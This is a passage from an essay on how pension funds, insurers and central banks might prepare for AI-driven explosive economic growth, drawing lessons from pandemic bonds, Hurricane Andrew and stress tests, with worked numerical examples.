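After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, the World Bank wanted a way to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak. In 2017, it arranged up to $425 million of insurance, mostly by selling bonds. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of their money would go to the affected countries.

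The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions a coronavirus outbreak had to meet before any payment was made. The outbreak had to last at least twelve weeks and cause at least 250 cases and 250 deaths in eligible countries. At least two countries had to have 20 or more deaths each, and cases had to be growing exponentially. An independent firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the figures. The twelve-week rule alone prevented any payment for Covid-19 before late March 2020.

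Gulf Times reported that AIR's earlier check did not trigger the bonds. On 17 April, AIR announced that the outbreak had met every condition, and ten days later the World Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money arrived by the end of September.

The insurance did quite well financially, paying out 1.8 times the $107.2 million that donors had spent on premiums. The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger was met. That figure probably understates how far the virus had spread, because many of these countries could not get enough tests to prove they had cases, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*. A country that could not afford tests was therefore less likely to qualify for money that would have helped it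 buy them. One investor conceded that the bonds had not achieved their aim of providing fast funding.

The insurance was also designed mainly for influenza. Its largest part, worth $275 million, would have paid in full for a severe influenza pandemic but only a sixth of that for a coronavirus.

The same World Bank programme had a separate cash fund that worked faster. A committee could decide to release the money, which arrived within days of approval. The fund paid $61.4 million for Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. Some of the insurance failed to pay out during the 2018 epidemic, according to Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020). The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

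This weakens the case for automatic triggers somewhat. The committee acted quickly because it already had the money and existed only to spend it on outbreaks, whereas a parliament that has to find money for displaced workers may argue for months. A government could combine the two methods by letting a small body release the first payments on early evidence and making the larger ones automatic. The automatic payments would need an indicator that the government could still measure in the emergency. Payroll-tax records would probably work, because employers already file them.

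### Insurers after Hurricane Andrew

An industry study in 1986 considered how insurers would cope with hurricanes that cost $7 billion each. Hurricane Andrew hit the coast south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion, and about ten of them failed.

Most insurers had set their prices using claims from the previous few decades. Those records were accurate, but few severe hurricanes had hit Florida in those years, and many more people had since moved to its coast, so a hurricane could now destroy more houses.

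AIR, the firm that later checked the pandemic bonds, already had a better method. Its computer model simulated thousands of possible hurricanes and estimated the damage each would do to the buildings standing at the time. On the day of the storm, AIR told clients that losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers had paid little attention to such models before then.

After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, insurers quickly adopted catastrophe models, raised prices and bought more reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Investors put about $4 billion into new reinsurance companies in Bermuda, and Florida created a public fund to share the cost of future storms. Four hurricanes hit the state in 2004 and cost insurers more than $20 billion, but few insurers failed.

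Insurers achieved part of this resilience by no longer covering many houses near the coast, whose owners had to turn to insurers of last resort that the state had set up. The new models also had gaps. Early estimates of the losses from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 left out much of the flooding after New Orleans's levees broke.

The recovery is still the clearest success among the six cases, and it supports testing a business against many simulated futures. But home insurers had about a century of hurricane records to check their models against, and they could raise their prices every year. Institutions facing explosive growth may lack these advantages. A life insurer, for example, cannot raise prices on policies it has already sold.

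### How the failures compare

The table lists the main failure in each case, though several cases involved more than one.

| Kind of failure | Main case | What the planners had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event left out | Federal Reserve stress test | A detailed recession scenario | Rising interest rates |
| Plan not acted on | British pandemic exercises | A written list of weaknesses | Someone responsible for fixing each one |
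| Hedge dropped for its cost | CalPERS | Options that paid in a crash | Agreement on how long to keep paying |
| Trigger too late | Pandemic bonds | Money that investors had already put up | Conditions that poor countries could meet early |
| Hedge that created a new risk | British pension funds | Protection against falling rates | Enough cash for a sharp rise |
| Lesson learned only after the loss | Hurricane Andrew | A working computer model | Insurers willing to use it |

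In most of these cases, someone had noticed the danger beforehand. The Bank of England had called in 2018 for closer monitoring of LDI borrowing, SVB had breached its own limits, the Cygnus participants had written down what was wrong, and AIR had built its model. Better analysis would probably have achieved little unless somebody also had the authority, the money and a deadline to act on it. Shell's planners also had difficulty getting people to act on their 1972 oil scenarios.

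CalPERS is different because its managers looked at the evidence and made a defensible choice that turned out badly. A board preparing for explosive growth should expect some of its sensible decisions to look foolish later.

### Successes that leave little evidence

Governments set up inquiries after disasters and rarely after quiet years, so a collection of cases like this one makes preparation look worse than it is. During the Ebola epidemic, for example, British officials screened travellers at airports and traced the contacts of infected people, and the country had three cases and no further spread. Hallett's report calls the response a notable success, but few people remember it, and no one can be sure how many cases there would have been without it.

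The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to judge whether preparation prevented harm. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers might have read 2000 as 1900. The US government estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the money had been wasted. They pointed out that Italy and Russia had spent far less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for everyone. Both arguments have some merit, and the dispute can't be settled because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

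A government that prepared for explosive growth would face the same argument. If it spent $1 billion on a dormant payment system and no boom came, voters would see only the cost. This is another reason to prefer preparations that also help in ordinary recessions, since people can see them work.

### The missing precedent

All six events had some precedent. British yields had often risen, though never so fast in the available records. Rising interest rates had ruined many American savings banks around 1980, share prices had crashed before, coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks of SARS and MERS, and a hurricane had devastated Miami in 1926. Planners could have used these precedents to estimate the damage, and critics can reasonably blame them for not doing so.

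No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30% a year. Guyana grew faster than that from 2022 to 2024, after foreign companies began pumping oil off its coast. But it relied on equipment, capital and customers from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Guyana's experience may still help a government decide how to share sudden wealth, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when machines replace most workers.

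The six cases are therefore better evidence about how institutions behave than about what explosive growth would do to them. Boards will probably still tire of paying for insurance, and officials will still leave actions unassigned, whatever the danger is. The size of the losses and the order in which they would occur are much harder to infer from a hurricane or a bond crisis.

Explosive growth would make the economy richer, so a government might be able to afford a much larger rescue than after a pandemic. But the public institutions that helped pension funds in 2022 and bank depositors in 2023 were not in serious trouble themselves. A boom that upset interest rates, wages and tax revenue all at once could strain central banks and governments at the same time as everyone relying on them.

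## Pension funds

The British funds that ran short of cash in 2022 were defined-benefit funds, which promise each member a set pension. If their investments fall short, the employer usually has to pay more, or taxpayers do if the employer is a government. In a defined-contribution fund, each member has their own pot of savings, and their pension depends on how its investments perform. A sovereign wealth fund invests a government's savings and usually owes nobody a fixed sum, so it can wait out losses that would force a defined-benefit fund to ask the employer for more money.

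### What a promised pension would cost

Suppose a defined-benefit fund owes one inflation-proof payment of 100 in twenty years. At a real interest rate of 2%, it needs 67 today to cover it. It would need only 26 if the rate rose to 7%, as in the shared boom, but the full 100 if the rate fell to 0%, as in the concentrated boom.

The table shows what happens to a fund that starts with exactly 67. The fund hedges by buying a bond that pays out on the same date as the pension, and keeps the rest of its money on deposit, where the value stays the same.

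| Share of the promise hedged | Assets in the shared boom | Promise covered | Assets in the concentrated boom | Promise covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 260% | 67 | 67% |
| Half | 47 | 180% | 84 | 84% |
| All | 26 | 100% | 100 | 100% |

A full hedge covers the promise in both booms, which is a strong argument for it when economists disagree about which way rates would move. But the fund gives up a surplus of 41 in the shared boom.

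Trustees who wanted to minimize their maximum regret would hedge about 44% of the promise. That would leave the fund 18 short in the concentrated boom, when its members and their employer might be least able to make up the difference. Requiring a minimum level of cover is probably the better rule, because avoiding a shortfall, which can mean smaller pensions, matters more than gaining a surplus.

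Many funds hedge with borrowing or derivatives so that they can keep more money in shares. They must then find cash when rates rise, as the British funds did in 2022. If the fund in the example hedged the whole promise with derivatives, a rise in the real rate from 2% to 3% would cost it 12 in cash. A rise to 7% would cost it 41, more than 60% of its assets, even though the value of its promise would have fallen by the same amount.

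The trustees could keep 41 in cash and short-term bonds and only 26 in shares, which would be safe but sacrifice a lot of growth. They could instead keep 22 in cash and short-term bonds, enough for a two-point rise in rates, and agree beforehand which assets to sell if rates rose further. The second option relies on being able to sell those assets quickly, when other funds may be selling too.

### Falling behind a richer country

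A fund could pay everything it promised and still leave its pensioners far behind everyone else. If output per person grew 30% a year for five years, a pension that rose only with prices would fall to about 27% of its starting level relative to output per person, for example from 40% to 11%.

Index-linked pensions might not keep up with the cost of care, even if they could still buy as much as before on average. A price index covers what the whole population buys, and old people need more care than most. If wages doubled in the shared boom, care-home fees might nearly double while cheaper software and manufactured goods held the index down.

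Linking pensions to wages would solve this in the shared boom but hurt pensioners in the concentrated one, where their pensions would fall by a quarter along with wages. A price-linked pension that began at half the average wage would keep its purchasing power in the concentrated boom, and would end up at two thirds of the average wage because wages had fallen.

Whether trustees should worry about members' relative living standards depends partly on the scheme's rules. The Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association (LACERA), a $94 billion fund, says in *A Regular Meeting of the Board of Investments* (2026) that its mission is to "produce, protect and provide the promised benefits". On that reading, trustees owe members only the promised benefits, and would breach their duty by gambling with those benefits to help members keep up with the economy.

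This seems right for a fund that can barely pay what it owes. It is less convincing where trustees may grant extra pension increases from a surplus, or where they choose investments for defined-contribution members, who have no promised benefit to protect.

Raising the pension to match the five years of growth would also be expensive. It would pay 371 instead of 100, which at a real rate of 7% would cost 96 today. The unhedged fund has 67, enough for about 70% of that, while the fully hedged fund has 26, enough only for the original 100. If a fund fully hedges a price-linked promise, its members will therefore fall behind in the shared boom.

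A conditional rule would be a reasonable compromise. The fund would always raise pensions in line with prices, and would add more only while its assets exceeded, say, 120% of what it owed. In the shared boom, the half-hedged fund could raise pensions by half and still have 120% cover. In the concentrated boom, the rule would cost nothing, though the fund would still have the shortfall from hedging only half. Trustees and employers would have to agree on the rule beforehand, because an employer that saw a large surplus would probably want some of it back.

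### Shrinking payrolls and longer lives

A fund with a deficit usually plans to close it over many years with contributions set as a percentage of payroll. Randazzo, in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, notes that most of these plans assume payroll will grow. If AI lets a government do the same work with fewer staff, the government has to contribute a larger percentage or take longer to close the deficit.

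For example, suppose a government has a payroll of 100 and pays 10 a year towards its pension deficit. It expects both figures to grow by 3% a year, so after ten years it would pay 13.4 on a payroll of 134, still 10%. The same payment would take 13.4% of the payroll if the payroll had not grown, and about 18% if it had fallen by a quarter.

Smaller payrolls also mean that members earn fewer new pension rights, and lower wages reduce pensions based on final pay. But these savings do not reduce the pensions of people who have already retired, who may account for most of what a mature fund owes. In the concentrated boom, lower interest rates would create a new deficit for such a fund just as the payroll that should pay for it was shrinking. Trustees who tested these risks separately would underestimate the danger. Randazzo adds that tax revenue, which ultimately backs public pensions, could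 fall at the same time.

AI could also help people live longer, and actuaries might take years to notice. Suppose retirees draw their pensions for 28 years instead of 23. At a real rate of 2%, this raises the cost of each pension by 16%. At 7% the increase is only 8%, because money set aside for the extra payments has decades to grow. At 0% it is 22%. Longer lives would therefore cost a fund most in the concentrated boom.

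### When members bear the outcome

A member of a defined-contribution fund who retires with $183,000 could buy an inflation-proof income of about $10,000 a year for 23 years at a real interest rate of 2%, ignoring fees. The same savings would buy about $16,200 a year at 7%, but only about $8,000 at 0%. However, many funds move members into bonds as they approach retirement. If those bonds were long-term, they would lose value in the shared boom, and the loss would cancel much of the gain from higher rates.

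In the concentrated boom, younger members' wages would fall and they would have less to save. Shares would help if they included the companies that profited, but a young worker with a small pot would gain little even if it tripled. Trustees can choose a broad default portfolio, but this would not make up for thirty years of lost contributions.

### What large funds have tested

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, publishes one of the most detailed tests of how AI could affect a large portfolio. Despite its name, the fund pays no pensions to individuals. A branch of Norges Bank, the country's central bank, manages it.

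Each year, Norges Bank Investment Management picks a few damaging scenarios by weighing how likely and how severe they are. It translates each scenario into changes in dividend growth, inflation expectations, real interest rates and the extra returns that investors demand for holding shares or long-term bonds. It then estimates the effect on everything the fund owns. The table shows the results for the end of 2025 from its *Stress testing*.

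| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| Fragmented world | −49% | −5% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% |
| Extreme weather | −24% | −10% | −20% |

In the AI correction scenario, spending on AI fails to raise productivity, investors expect lower profits, and the fund loses 7,439 billion kroner. That is a larger share of the fund than the 30% the manager estimates today's portfolio would lose in a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. Bonds gain only because the scenario assumes central banks cut interest rates.

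A year earlier, the loss in a similar scenario was 18%. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, a September 2026 letter to the finance ministry, notes that the market had become more concentrated since then. By early November, the fund had lost about 8% in just over four months, mainly on American companies, according to Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026).

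All four scenarios are bad for the fund, and none is an AI boom. No large pension fund or sovereign wealth fund appears to have published figures for both an AI boom and a crash. Some may have produced them privately, since Norges Bank, for example, keeps the details of its ongoing geopolitical scenarios secret.

Other funds discuss a boom only in words. Australia's sovereign wealth fund, the Future Fund, calls AI breakthroughs with major productivity gains "entirely plausible" in InvestorDaily's *Future Fund warns era of government bonds to diversify equity related risk*. Singapore's GIC describes its approach as "prepare, not predict" in its *Report Highlights*. Schroders' *AI economic scenarios* covers both an "AI Boom" and an "AI Bust", but Schroders is an asset manager and does not pay the pensions of its clients' members.

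The manager could add a boom to the Norwegian test with its existing method, by changing the same drivers in other directions. Suppose real rates rose from 2% to 7% and the fund's bonds behaved like a single payment due in seven years. The bonds would lose about 28% of their value, and since they make up 27% of the fund, its shares would have to rise by about 11% to offset the loss. A defined-benefit fund would learn even more from this test, because it would also have to revalue the pensions it has promised.

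LACERA has taken the earlier step of measuring its exposure to AI. Its staff counted companies that sell AI or build its infrastructure, and companies whose revenues, costs or competitive position AI affects. In July 2026 they estimated that these made up between 8% and 19% of the fund, or $7.1 billion to $16.8 billion, and noted that there is no standard way to measure this. If those holdings lost half their value, as in the no boom case, the fund would lose between $3.5 billion and $8.4 billion. That estimate may be too low, because shares of every kind fall in the Norwegian test's AI correction.

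Randazzo reports that the largest US public pension funds have 8.6% of their assets in about 50 listed AI-related companies, mostly because those companies have come to dominate the market.

### Broad ownership or a limit on AI shares

Talwani (2026) reports in *Future Fund looks beyond AI winners to hedge risk* that the Future Fund spreads its exposure across listed shares, private equity, venture capital and infrastructure rather than relying on a few AI winners. Private holdings could provide some of the stakes that households cannot buy in Chen's model, but they are hard to sell in a crisis.

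The pension consultant Meketa, which advises LACERA, thinks a wide spread of winners and losers is more likely than a general collapse. If Meketa's *What if AI Is Not a Bubble?* (2026) is right, broad ownership would work better than avoiding AI or betting on a few likely winners, and would offset some of the losses on older companies that AI puts out of business.

A limit on AI shares would reduce the damage from a crash, but Norges Bank advises against limits on single companies, sectors or countries. It argues that such limits could make the fund miss the companies with the best prospects, and finds that stricter limits on single companies would have lowered returns since 1994. AI exposure is also spread across many sectors, and a company could escape a limit by splitting in two, which would leave the risk unchanged.

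The objection about definitions is strong, but the historical one is weaker, because limits will always look bad over a period when the largest companies did unusually well. Norges Bank itself notes that US market concentration peaked in the late 1960s and around 2000, and that about a decade of weak returns followed each peak, though it cautions that two peaks are too few to prove much.

Norges Bank's advice suits a fund with a long horizon and no fixed pensions to pay. A defined-benefit fund has less room for losses, so it could set a limit on its losses rather than on its AI holdings. Its trustees would decide how far assets could fall relative to the pensions owed before they had to cut pensions or ask for emergency contributions. They would then reduce the fund's holdings of all kinds of shares until it could withstand something like the Norwegian AI correction without reaching that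 point. With this approach, the trustees would not have to agree on which companies count as AI.

Rebalancing rules also affect how much a fund would gain from an AI boom. The Norwegian fund aims to hold 70% of its money in shares, so it sells shares after they rise and buys after they fall. If its shares tripled while its other assets stayed the same, shares would reach 87.5% of the fund and it would sell a fifth of them. Those sales would reduce its returns if the boom continued and limit its losses if a crash followed. Either way, the fund would keep most of its shares.

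### When to look again

LACERA last completed a full review of its investment mix in 2024 and plans to finish the next in 2027. That interval is sensible in ordinary times, but if the economy grew 30% a year, it would be 2.2 times as large after three years.

A board could keep its regular timetable and also agree to meet within a month of certain events, such as a one-percentage-point move in long-term real rates in either direction, or payroll falling 5% below what its contribution plan assumed. A false alarm would do little harm, because it would lead only to an extra meeting. Norges Bank already reviews the probabilities of its geopolitical scenarios every quarter, using market data and other indicators.

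It also warns that losses will often occur before a fund can act, and that a fund as large as Norway's cannot sell quickly in a crisis. The meeting would therefore be more useful for decisions the board controls, such as how much cash to hold for the hedge, what contributions to request and whether to pay extra pension increases.

### Legal duty and career risk

Trustees may fear that preparing for something so unlikely would breach their duty to invest prudently. That is a serious objection to putting a large part of a fund into AI shares because of a 1% chance of explosive growth, but a weak objection to testing whether the fund could pay its pensions in a boom. Courts in many countries judge trustees mainly on whether they took reasonable care with what they knew, so a record of examining the risk would probably help them. *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI's Systemic Risks*,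 an opinion piece in Pension Policy International, goes further and argues that prudence and loyalty require trustees to assess the risks that AI poses to the whole portfolio. The piece is mostly about data centres and the climate, but its argument applies equally well to interest rates and wages.

The risk to managers' careers may be harder to overcome. According to GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government's Portfolio for the Year 2025/26*, diversification reduced its returns when markets were strong but gave it more protection when they fell. A manager who accepts that trade-off can trail other funds for years and lose the job before markets fall. The cost of CalPERS's crash insurance was similarly hard to defend.

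Norges Bank publishes its stress tests so that the public knows large losses are possible and is less likely to demand a change of strategy when they come. Its investment chief, Nicolai Tangen, called for "mental preparedness" in *The Finance Speech* (2026). A hedged pension fund could publish a boom scenario for the same reason, since its members might otherwise be angry to learn that it had missed a surplus.

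Some preparations carry much less career risk than options or extra cash. For example, a rule for sharing a future surplus with pensioners does not affect this year's returns, so a board could adopt it without anyone having to explain poor results.

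## Insurers

Unlike a pension fund, a life insurer has no employer to ask for more money if it runs short. An insurer that covers businesses against lawsuits can usually decide each year to raise its prices or stop selling the cover, so the danger for it is a surge in claims within a single year.

### When savers leave

A jump in interest rates would tempt savers to cash in their life policies for the amounts fixed by contract. Suppose an insurer has promised a saver $100 in ten years and holds a bond that will pay exactly that. At an interest rate of 2%, the bond is worth $82, and the saver can cash in the policy for $80. If the rate jumps to 7%, the bond is worth $51, but the saver can still take $80, which would grow to $157 in ten years. Each saver who leaves then costs the insurer $29. An insurer with $8 of spare capital per policy would fail once about 27% of its savers had left.

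If all policyholders kept their policies, the insurer would lose nothing. Some would keep them because of tax penalties for leaving, or because poor health would make a new policy expensive. But Italy's insurance supervisor had to freeze withdrawals from the life insurer Eurovita in February 2023, after interest rates had risen less than they would in the shared boom.

The Bank of England's *Life Insurance Stress Test* (2025) assumed that interest rates would fall. This was reasonable for the firms it tested, which hold over 90% of Britain's bulk annuities, according to Hymans Robertson's *Under Pressure* (2025). Insurers sell these annuities to pension funds that want to transfer their pension obligations, and pensioners cannot cash them in. The test is much less informative about savings policies in a shared boom.

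An insurer can protect itself by selling new policies whose cash-in value falls when interest rates rise. Savers who cash in early would then bear the loss.

### Longer lives

If AI sped up medical progress, people would live longer and insurers would pay out more on annuities, as pension funds would on pensions. If what an insurer owed rose by 16%, as in the pension example, an insurer that had held $108 for every $100 it owed would be $8 short for each of those $100. Reinsurance might not help much, because the same cures would raise costs for every company that had taken on this risk.

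Selling life insurance as well as annuities gives an insurer some protection against longer lives, because it pays death benefits later. At a real interest rate of 2%, an insurer needs $67 today for a $100 death payment due in twenty years, and only $61 if the death comes five years later. But at 0% it needs $100 either way. Most of this protection would therefore disappear in the concentrated boom, when longer lives would cost annuity sellers the most. Fixed-term life policies would protect the insurer better, because they pay nothing to customers who outlive the term.

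### One faulty model, many claims

Liability insurance works best when customers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 900 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim caused by AI. It should expect nine claims a year, and if the mistakes are unrelated, it will almost never face more than 20.

Suppose instead that the firms rely on three AI models, with 300 firms using each, and a fault in a model causes a claim at every firm that uses it. The average is still nine claims a year, but in 97% of years there are none, and in the other 3% the insurer owes at least $3 billion. If capital costs 8% a year, holding $3 billion costs $240 million, on top of $90 million in average claims. The firms would have to pay about $330 million a year for cover, compared with about $106 million if their mistakes were unrelated and the insurer needed only $200 million of capital.

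The real market is similarly concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the risk of a shared model failing does not pass two standard tests of insurability, because losses are not independent and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

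Trout and colleagues point out that most developers keep a backup model from another supplier. A backup helps if a model stops working, but less if the model keeps running but makes mistakes that nobody notices. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims.

A single court ruling that widened liability for AI could also create many claims at once, whatever models the insured firms used. In either boom, AI would be doing much more of the work, so an insurer that had set its limits in an ordinary year could see its exposure multiply before the policies came up for renewal.

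### Lending to data centres

Insurers also invest their customers' money, and more of it is going into AI. *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes how pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are financing data centres with long-term money. In the first part of 2026, AI-linked companies issued $140 billion of investment-grade bonds, almost as much as all other companies together.

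Slok considers this safer than the late 1990s technology boom, which relied on shares and short-term bank credit. A data centre that lasts twenty years suits a lender with twenty-year obligations better than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Large technology companies also guarantee many of the private loans, and lenders can claim land and chips if the borrower defaults. Slok works for Apollo, an investment firm that owns a large annuity insurer, so his employer has a financial interest in this argument.

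The argument is good for annuities but weaker for savings policies, because those customers can withdraw their money too. Private loans are hard to sell quickly, so an insurer that had lent heavily to data centres could run out of cash if a jump in interest rates led savers to withdraw.

Chips also lose value much faster than buildings. Suppose an insurer lends $100 million over twenty years against $60 million of land and buildings and $60 million of chips. If the chips lose a quarter of their remaining value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assumed for AI equipment, they are worth $19 million after four years. If the borrower repays evenly, it still owes $80 million, but the collateral is worth $79 million even without a crash. In a crash, many lenders would try to sell the same kinds of chips. The guarantees would still help, but they come from a few companies whose shares and bonds the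 insurer may already own.

Slok expects the effects of better-than-expected AI to build slowly, perhaps over more than a decade, and a disappointment to hit markets faster. His analysis does not cover explosive growth. In the shared boom, borrowers might repay every loan in full, but an insurer that had to sell the loans early would still take a loss. *Top UK Regulator Says Banks Are Trimming AI Risk as Alarm Grows* (Noonan, 2026) reports that British banks have begun to reduce their exposure to AI.

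### The 1-in-200 standard

The European Union's insurance rules, Solvency II, require each insurer to hold enough capital to survive a loss so severe that it has only a 1-in-200 chance of happening in the next year. Britain has kept this standard in its own version of the rules.

A 0.5% chance each year adds up to

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%

over twenty years, and to 14% over thirty. Someone who buys a twenty-year annuity from an insurer that only just meets the standard therefore has nearly a one-in-ten chance of seeing it face a loss larger than its capital was meant to absorb.

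That overstates the danger somewhat, because insurers can rebuild their capital after a bad year. They also revalue all their future payments every year, so a slow change should show up in the valuation as soon as actuaries recognise it, though they may recognise it late. If longer lives raised the cost of annuities by 1.5% a year for ten years, the total increase would be 16%, although no single year would look extreme.

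The standard also relies on a model of losses, which has to be based on past records. Even 200 years of records would have a 37% chance of containing no 1-in-200-year loss. Businesses have used large language models widely for only about four years, and a loss that rare would have a 2% chance of occurring in that time, so the absence of a disaster so far is almost no evidence that the risk is small.

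Insurers have had to rely on opinion instead. *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) reports a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The association offered members 65 AI loss scenarios and received 144 responses, enough to analyse only four scenarios. Respondents showed only modest concern overall, but 58% of those who considered faulty professional advice thought a loss might reach the policy's full limit. The questions covered the size of individual losses, so the survey is little help in estimating what would happen if thousands of customers claimed at once.

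Scenarios could fill some of this gap. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modelled the economic damage from systemic events in 107 countries, at three levels of severity. The events they list are pandemics, cyber-attacks, extreme weather, economic stagnation and geopolitical conflict. In May 2026, British supervisors ran a three-week live exercise for general insurers that combined cyber disruption, natural catastrophes and a market fall (KPMG, 2026). Lloyd's' *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) says the exercise highlighted its market's resilience. However, the exercise is weak evidence of how the market would cope if a widely used AI model failed, and even weaker evidence of how it would cope with a boom.

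The Bank of England is considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Rees, 2026). The test would be most useful to insurers if it included a sharp rise in interest rates as well as a fall in AI shares.

### Exclusions and dedicated AI cover

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In March 2026 it accounted for over 90% of their exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues.

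Many insurers are now removing coverage for AI-related claims. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. It excludes claims "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. By Leung and colleagues' count, Berkley's form excludes 39 of 55 AI-related threats.

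US state regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers have filed. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so approval doesn't mean that most businesses have lost their cover. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that cyber or property insurance may still pay if, for example, a failed AI logistics system disrupts a supply chain.

A few insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Munich Re has insured companies against declining model performance since 2018, and some newer policies pay up to $50 million for problems such as invented answers and data leaks. Trout and colleagues say the largest users will need ten to a hundred times as much. They think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and test customers' AI systems themselves. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and the forecast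 looks optimistic while so many firms depend on three suppliers. Testing can make failures rarer, but a fault in a shared model could still lead many firms to claim at once.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Private insurers could probably absorb an AI disaster costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger disasters, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government insurance program for AI developers. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee based on the estimated risk.

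The United States already does something similar for nuclear power. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs them both. This gave insurers the confidence to cover a new technology with little loss history.

Terrorism insurance shows what can happen without such an arrangement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover that many loan contracts required. Airlines grounded planes and developers halted large building projects until the government stepped in.

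Critics object that public insurance subsidises risk-taking, and there is evidence that the American terrorism scheme did. Trout replies that governments already carry this risk for free, because nobody believes they would refuse to help after a disaster. Trout adds that charging developers a fee could make them more careful.

Whether the reply works depends on how the government sets the fee. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $100 million on safety. The spending would prevent $250 million of damage on average. But a developer without insurance can lose only its $10 billion, so the spending would save it $50 million on average, and it would probably not spend the money. If the government covered the damage for a flat fee, the spending would save the developer nothing. If the fee equalled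 the expected damage, the spending would cut the fee from $500 million to $250 million, which would more than cover its cost.

The nuclear scheme is a poor model here because it based government fees on a plant's maximum power rather than on how safely the operator ran it. Trout would base the fees on regular surveys of experts, including the developers. A scoring rule would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy. To stop developers from understating their own risk, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But honest experts can still be badly wrong, so the government should also require safety audits and leave developers with a substantial share of any loss.

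Leung and colleagues rank a government backstop last among six arrangements likely to emerge, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A law written before a disaster could settle some of these disputes in advance.

### What to carry, cap or exclude

Insurers should be able to cover ordinary AI mistakes that affect one customer at a time if they can change their prices every year, as home insurers did after Hurricane Andrew. Other risks need tighter limits.

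| Risk | What the insurer should do | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's AI mistake | Carry it and reprice every year | The customer, above the policy limit |
| Failure of a shared model | Cap total claims from one failure | Customers, AI developers, perhaps the state |
| Longer lives | Carry a limited amount, with extra capital | Pension funds and retirees |
| Savers cashing in | Carry it on old policies and change the terms of new ones | Savers who leave early |
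| Data-centre loans | Cap total exposure to each guarantor | Other lenders and shareholders |
| A general fall in wages | Exclude it | Workers and governments |

A limit on each policy would not control an insurer's total losses if many customers relied on the same model. If 300 customers each had a $50 million limit, the insurer could owe $15 billion. A cap of $500 million on all claims from the same failure would protect the insurer, but if each customer lost $10 million, each would receive only about $1.7 million. The contract would also have to define a single failure carefully. After the September 2001 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

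Trout and colleagues recommend excluding such failures altogether for now, which would be simpler in principle. But without detailed computer logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. A cap at least guarantees customers some payment.

When an insurer excludes a risk, the customer is usually the first to pay for the resulting losses. If an uninsured business with $5 million in assets causes $20 million of harm, the people it injured could be left with $15 million of losses. They might recover some of that from the AI developer if the law makes developers liable. Before approving an exclusion, regulators should ask whether the businesses that lose cover could pay for the harm they might cause.

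## Central banks

A central bank cannot run out of its own currency, so it is much less likely to fail than an insurer. The greater danger is that it would set interest rates badly, because a boom would distort most of the evidence it uses to set them.

### Why a boom is hard to read

Central banks raise interest rates when spending outruns what the economy can produce, and lower them when spending falls short. AI could increase both spending and productive capacity at once. It makes some goods cheaper to produce, but building data centres uses chips, copper and electricity, and people whose AI shares have risen may spend more.

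AI will probably raise demand before it raises productivity. Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York argues in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that AI lowers inflation only if productivity rises faster than the cost of adopting AI. Firms have to pay for equipment and reorganisation before they see the gains, while investors and households may already be spending in anticipation. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that US smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record in October 2026.

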